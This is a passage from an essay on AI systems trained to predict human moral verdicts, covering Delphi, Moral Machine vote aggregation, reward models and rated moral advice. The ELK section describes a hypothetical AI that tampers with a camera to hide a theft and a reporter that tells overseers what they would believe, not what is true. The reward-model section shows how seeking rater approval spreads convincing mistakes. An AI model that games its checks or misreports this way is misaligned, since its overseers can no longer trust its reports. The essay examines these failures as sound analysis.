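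Talat and colleagues compare averaging people's moral views with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that somebody could check. They think it is a mistake to treat moral questions the same way. The average moral view usually reflects the status quo, and they give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share. A model trained on judgments from those places could learn the prejudice and output it as common sense.

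The examples of the ox and of prejudice against Roma people support slightly different conclusions. If moral questions had no right answers, nobody could say that the majority was wrong about Roma people, which Talat and colleagues clearly want to say. Their argument works better as a claim that we can't check a moral answer the way we can weigh an ox, so we can't find out from the verdicts alone how close their average is to the truth.

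They also think that morality develops through debate. Opponents of slavery disagreed with verdicts that their neighbours took for granted, and in time they changed many minds. Someone who receives a verdict from Delphi can't argue with the crowdworkers whose answers it was trained on. Nor do the crowdworkers have to answer for the verdict, since they judged other situations and have no control over how the model uses their answers.

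A narrower complaint is that Delphi's training data, the Norm Bank, mixes morality with medicine, manners, religion and politics. For example, Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy. This is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgment.

Jiang and colleagues answer several of these points in their 2025 paper. They say they release the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments, without endorsing them, and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They include manners deliberately, citing recent arguments in psychology that no clear line separates moral norms from social conventions. They prefer having Delphi learn from examples to programming in principles, partly because this leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They also cite evidence that moral systems in different societies have a lot in common.

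These answers are reasonable if researchers use Delphi to study opinion, but weaker if someone uses it to decide what to do, because a disclaimer doesn't make the verdict more likely to be right. Researchers who train a system on examples also have to make important choices, such as whose verdicts to collect and which situations to include. Jiang and colleagues accept that they couldn't avoid such choices entirely.

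Jiang and colleagues base their main defence of Delphi on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed finding moral principles by collecting people's judgments about many cases and looking for patterns, which is roughly what Delphi does. Rawls later decided that this wasn't enough, because the judgments could share a prejudice. He argued that when a principle conflicts with our judgment of a case, we should sometimes change the principle and sometimes the judgment. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi covers only the part of this method that starts from judgments about cases.

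### A million voters and a self-driving car

Delphi gives a single verdict for everyone. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) instead models each person separately and then combines the models. It uses data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two possible outcomes of a car accident. One outcome might kill three passengers, and the other a pedestrian and his dog. The researchers had about 18 million choices from 1.3 million people, or roughly 14 each.

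Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome by features such as the number of victims and their ages, and gave each voter a weight for each feature. If a voter's weights are 0.5 for each person saved and an extra 0.3 for each child, saving three adults scores 1.5 and saving two children scores 1.6. The model adds random variation to each score because people aren't perfectly consistent. With the amount of variation the researchers used, this voter would choose the children about 54 percent of the time.

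The method then averages the weights across all voters. When a car faces a real dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with the average weights and chooses the best. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in a model of this kind, this choice would also be a winning one under many common voting rules, so the car doesn't need to simulate an election. They meant the method only for cases where the car can't avoid the accident and the law doesn't settle what to do.

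The Moral Machine team originally set up the website to find out how people think about such cases. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed using the same data to automate decisions, because ethicists haven't agreed on principles that could settle them. They quote a suggestion from Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views might produce a morally better system than any one person, since individual mistakes would cancel out. As with a model of judges, combining views cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones.

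Averaging weights also treats minorities in an unexpected way, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show. They imagine two groups whose members all agree with one another, and represent each group's weights as an arrow of the same length. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average is an arrow between them, and the minority wins this share of the disputed cases:

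minority's share = angle between the average and the majority ÷ angle between the two groups

Suppose the minority is 30 percent of the population and the arrows are at right angles, so the groups disagree in half of all cases. The average lies about 23 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 23/90, or 26 percent, of the disputes. If the angle is 150 degrees, so the groups disagree in five cases out of six, the minority wins only about 13 percent. The groups can also exaggerate their preferences to pull the average towards them. Feffer and colleagues show that if the two groups' answers settle into a stable pair, the majority wins every dispute.

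Averaging honest answers still gives this minority more than a separate majority vote on each dispute, which would give it nothing. Drawing one person at random and following that person's preferences would give the minority its full 30 percent and remove any reason to exaggerate. But the outcome of an accident would then depend on a lottery, which Feffer and colleagues consider a serious drawback.

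These shares measure how fairly a system divides influence, but dividing influence fairly doesn't make its decisions right. Whether 30 percent is too little or too much depends on whether the minority is right or wrong about the disputed cases.

### Predicting a rater's approval

Companies that build chatbots often train them with a verdict predictor called a reward model. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, typically so that:

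probability that the rater prefers answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the rater should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The label is the rater's approval. An answer can win approval because it is true and helpful, or because it sounds confident and the rater didn't notice its mistake.

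An outcome predictor's forecast is usually its final output, whereas a reward model's predictions guide a search for answers that people will approve of. That search can make rare mistakes common, even if the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. Suppose one candidate answer in 100 contains a convincing mistake that raters like better than any sound answer. A chatbot that gave a random candidate would make such a mistake 1 percent of the time. If it generated 100 candidates and gave the one with the highest predicted approval, it would make one about 63 percent of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 100 contains such a mistake.

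*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, another predicts how people would rate that footage, and the system carries out the plan with the best predicted rating. A plan could score well by tampering with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there after a thief has taken it.

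To predict the footage correctly, the first model must have worked out that the plan involves tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The obvious method is to train it on simple cases in which people know the answer. They describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases:

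- The direct translator works out what the prediction model has inferred about the vault and puts it into human terms. Its answer is what a person should believe.
- The human simulator works out what a person who watched the footage would believe, and gives that answer.

In a simple case, a person watching can see that the diamond is gone, and both reporters answer "no" when asked whether it is still there. After successful tampering, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Christiano and colleagues don't know which one training would produce. But if people sometimes mislabel the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes. Similarly, if a court sometimes makes mistakes, a perfect predictor of its decisions matches them better than a perfect judge would.

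The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to several proposals for favouring the honest reporter. One proposal rewards reporters whose answers change more when the prediction model's internal state changes, since the human simulator doesn't use most of that state. But a human simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers without becoming more honest.

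Christiano and colleagues look for methods that would work even in the worst case, so their examples show what could go wrong but not how often it does. The distinction also applies to only part of moral judgment. If a model had inferred that a business plan would poison a river, and a rater who read the plan had missed it, the direct translator would report the poisoning, which could change the rater's verdict. The diamond is either in the vault or not, and people agree on what would settle the question. But if two people know all the facts about the river and still disagree about whether the jobs are worth the damage, it is much less clear what an honest reporter should report.

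### When people rate moral advice

Another way to assess a moral system is to have people rate its advice. In the first study in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of other people. The paper then compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from his column. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and rated the two about equally for nuance.

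Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison earlier with GPT-4, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. A representative sample of 299 US adults rated ten pairs of answers about why some act was or wasn't wrong, without knowing that one answer in each pair came from a machine. According to *The Psychologist*, participants tended to rate the AI's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational.

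*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, points out that the human answers in that experiment came from university undergraduates, and it attributes the result to writing style. It is not very surprising that GPT-4 writes clearer paragraphs than undergraduates. Poor writing can't easily explain the result of Dillion and colleagues, because their comparison was with Appiah, a leading ethicist and experienced columnist. But he wrote for newspaper readers who come back every week, and a column may be rated lower than an answer that sets out each consideration in turn.

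These ratings measure what readers think of the advice, and readers can find bad advice convincing. The persuasion test for judges has the same weakness. Even when a rating form asks whether the advice is "correct", the raters have no answer key to check it against. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be viewed with some skepticism, given how difficult the column's questions are.

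The result is also somewhat circular. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on people's ratings of its answers, and Dillion and colleagues then tested it with the same kind of ratings. A high score shows that the training worked and that the approval carried over to new raters and harder questions. To test whether the advice was good, researchers would need another measure, such as whether people who followed it still thought a year later that they had done the right thing. Even that would leave out the other people the decision affected.

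### From judges to crowds

Much of the argument about courts also applies to moral verdicts. A system that reproduces a crowd's verdicts reproduces the crowd's errors, and Delphi's answers about poor people are a small example. We can bound how often the system is right only if we know how often the crowd is right, and nobody has measured that.

Ranking systems by match rate can also hide an improvement. Jiang and colleagues built Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi's outputs with explicit moral rules. It did 3.7 percent better than Delphi on a set of extreme questions from the public website, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, but about 2 percent worse on the Norm Bank. If developers ranked the two only by how well they matched the Norm Bank, they would choose Delphi, even though it did worse on the extreme questions. Some of the 2 percent may well be new mistakes,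 though, and developers can't tell from the labels how much.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gives another example of a departure from people's verdicts that is hard to interpret. In car-accident dilemmas, people spared the young about 50 percentage points more often than the old, while for most models in the GPT-4o family the difference was about 20 points. Someone who thinks age shouldn't count would call the smaller gap an improvement, but someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible would call it a mistake.

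Facts that shouldn't matter can change a moral system's answer, just as the procedure section of a judgment can help predict a court's decision. In the human-rights test, many of the statements differed only in the kind of person they described. Knowing the kind of person helps predict public opinion, but a moral adviser that used it to decide who may own property would treat people unjustly.

The label also leaves out the reasons for a verdict. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) gives an example from mathematics. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller, so a system that perfectly predicted their answers would get 6 ÷ ½ wrong whenever they did, because it would have learned about people rather than division. The paper also cites work by Albrecht and colleagues in which language models scored above human level on ethics datasets but still failed at moral fundamentals.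 We can find errors in mathematics by checking a proof, but a moral system would have to give its reasons before anyone could look for an error, and people might then disagree about whether it was one.

### What a court has and a crowd lacks

The comparison with courts has an important limit, because courts have authority. When the Supreme Court decides what a statute means, its decision becomes part of the law, and lower courts have to follow it even if most law professors think it is mistaken. A model that correctly forecasts the Court's decisions therefore predicts what the law will require, as well as how the justices will behave. This makes Holmes's prediction theory at least plausible for law.

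A crowd's verdict has no such effect on most moral questions. If 90 percent of crowdworkers approved of cheating a foreigner, cheating him would still be wrong, and nobody would have a duty to do it. A moral relativist might reply that right and wrong are whatever a society accepts. Even on that view, a society's norms are those its members live by and enforce on one another, and quick answers from people paid to label short phrases are only evidence of those norms.

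Manners, which make up a good part of the Norm Bank, are an exception because they do depend on what people around you think. Delphi outputs "normal" for kissing an acquaintance on the cheek in France and "rude" for doing it in Vietnam, and an accurate prediction of local opinion would nearly settle whether it's rude. But the opinion has to be that of the people who live there, so American crowdworkers' views don't determine what counts as good table manners in India.

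A court usually records its reasons, so a researcher who suspects an error can read the judgment and look for the mistaken step. A typical entry in the Norm Bank has only a situation and a short verdict such as "it's rude". If two crowdworkers disagreed, the data may not show whether they imagined different facts or had different values.

A losing party can often appeal, and a later court can overrule an earlier decision, as the Supreme Court did with *Plessy* in *Brown*. People change their moral views as well, but the labels from 2021 stay the same until someone collects new ones. Talat and colleagues note that some legal systems, including the EU's, let people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights. But if a moral model is part of a larger system, the people affected might not know that it gave a verdict they could challenge.

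A high match rate is less useful in a moral system than in a system that predicts court decisions. A litigant is bound by the court's decision whether or not it is right, so an accurate forecast is useful. Someone deciding whether to report a friend's crime might want to know what most people would think, but can still ask whether they would be right.

### Better verdicts to predict

Defenders of verdict-trained systems could accept all this and propose to predict better verdicts. People's first reactions are often hasty or uninformed, so a system could instead learn from the judgments they make after reading the relevant facts, hearing objections and taking their time. Researchers can collect such judgments, which would probably contain fewer mistakes. This is an improvement over asking a crowdworker to label a phrase in a few seconds.

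People can reflect in different ways and end up with different answers. Suppose a shop doubles the price of bottled water after a flood, and 80 out of 100 people call this wrong. The number falls to 50 after an economist explains to them that high prices attract more deliveries, then rises to 70 after they also meet a family who couldn't afford the water. A researcher with these results would have to decide which number reflects people's considered judgment. Giving people more information doesn't settle this, because someone has to choose which information to give and in what order.

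No dataset can contain fully idealised judgments, the ones people would reach if they knew everything relevant and reasoned without bias, because nobody has ever made one. A model would have to extrapolate from ordinary judgments, and researchers couldn't check the result without already knowing the answer. This is close to the problem of the vault, where developers want to know what people should believe but can train a model only on what people actually believe.

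Another proposal is to copy someone with better judgment than the crowd. An early program called MedEthEx learned from a professional medical ethicist, who worked through cases such as a patient refusing treatment. She rated how much each option served or violated four duties, including respect for the patient's autonomy, and said which option was right. The program then predicted what she would advise in new cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, and that medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical theories. A hospital would have to choose an ethicist before using the program, which couldn't help with that choice.

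Developers can also reduce biases they know about. Jiang and colleagues took about 78,000 queries from Delphi's public website, many of them about race, gender or religion, and paid crowdworkers to correct the answers. Retraining Delphi on the corrected answers cut its error rate on the human-rights test from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. This correction depended on a standard from outside the original verdicts. The researchers already believed that everyone has the rights in the Universal Declaration, so they knew where to look for errors and what to count as one.

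The method can't find a bias that the developers and their crowdworkers share. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem absurd in a later one. A team that cleaned a set of moral labels in 1800 might have removed some prejudices of the time but would probably have kept many that we would now remove first.

The most promising proposal is to treat people's verdicts as evidence about what is right instead of as the target. Suppose a crowd is right about a certain kind of question 80 percent of the time. If we had no opinion about an act and the crowd called it wrong, we should be 80 percent confident that it is wrong. But if a good argument had already made us 95 percent confident that the act was fine, the crowd's verdict should lower our confidence only to about 83 percent. Such a system could reach a different verdict from the crowd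 without counting the difference as an error. The crowd's accuracy is hard to estimate, though, because we would need a set of moral questions whose answers we already knew.

Delphi-Hybrid does something similar without such a number. It collects Delphi's verdicts on a situation, on paraphrases of it and on its parts, and adds verdicts from ten rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed, such as "do not kill". It then selects the answer that leaves the fewest conflicts among them. For "mass genocide for greater good", the final answer is negative, although Delphi's verdict on achieving a greater good is positive. This is a simple version of Rawls's method of checking judgments about cases and general principles against each other.

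Someone still had to choose Gert's rules, and a utilitarian, who judges acts only by how much good they do, would have chosen differently. Part of the gap between what people think and what is right therefore comes from the choice of rules. But rules are easier to argue about than the average of 1.7 million labels. Jiang and colleagues note that users can trace an answer to a particular rule and change the rule if they disagree. This allows some of the debate that Talat and colleagues found missing, at least for people who can see and edit the rules.
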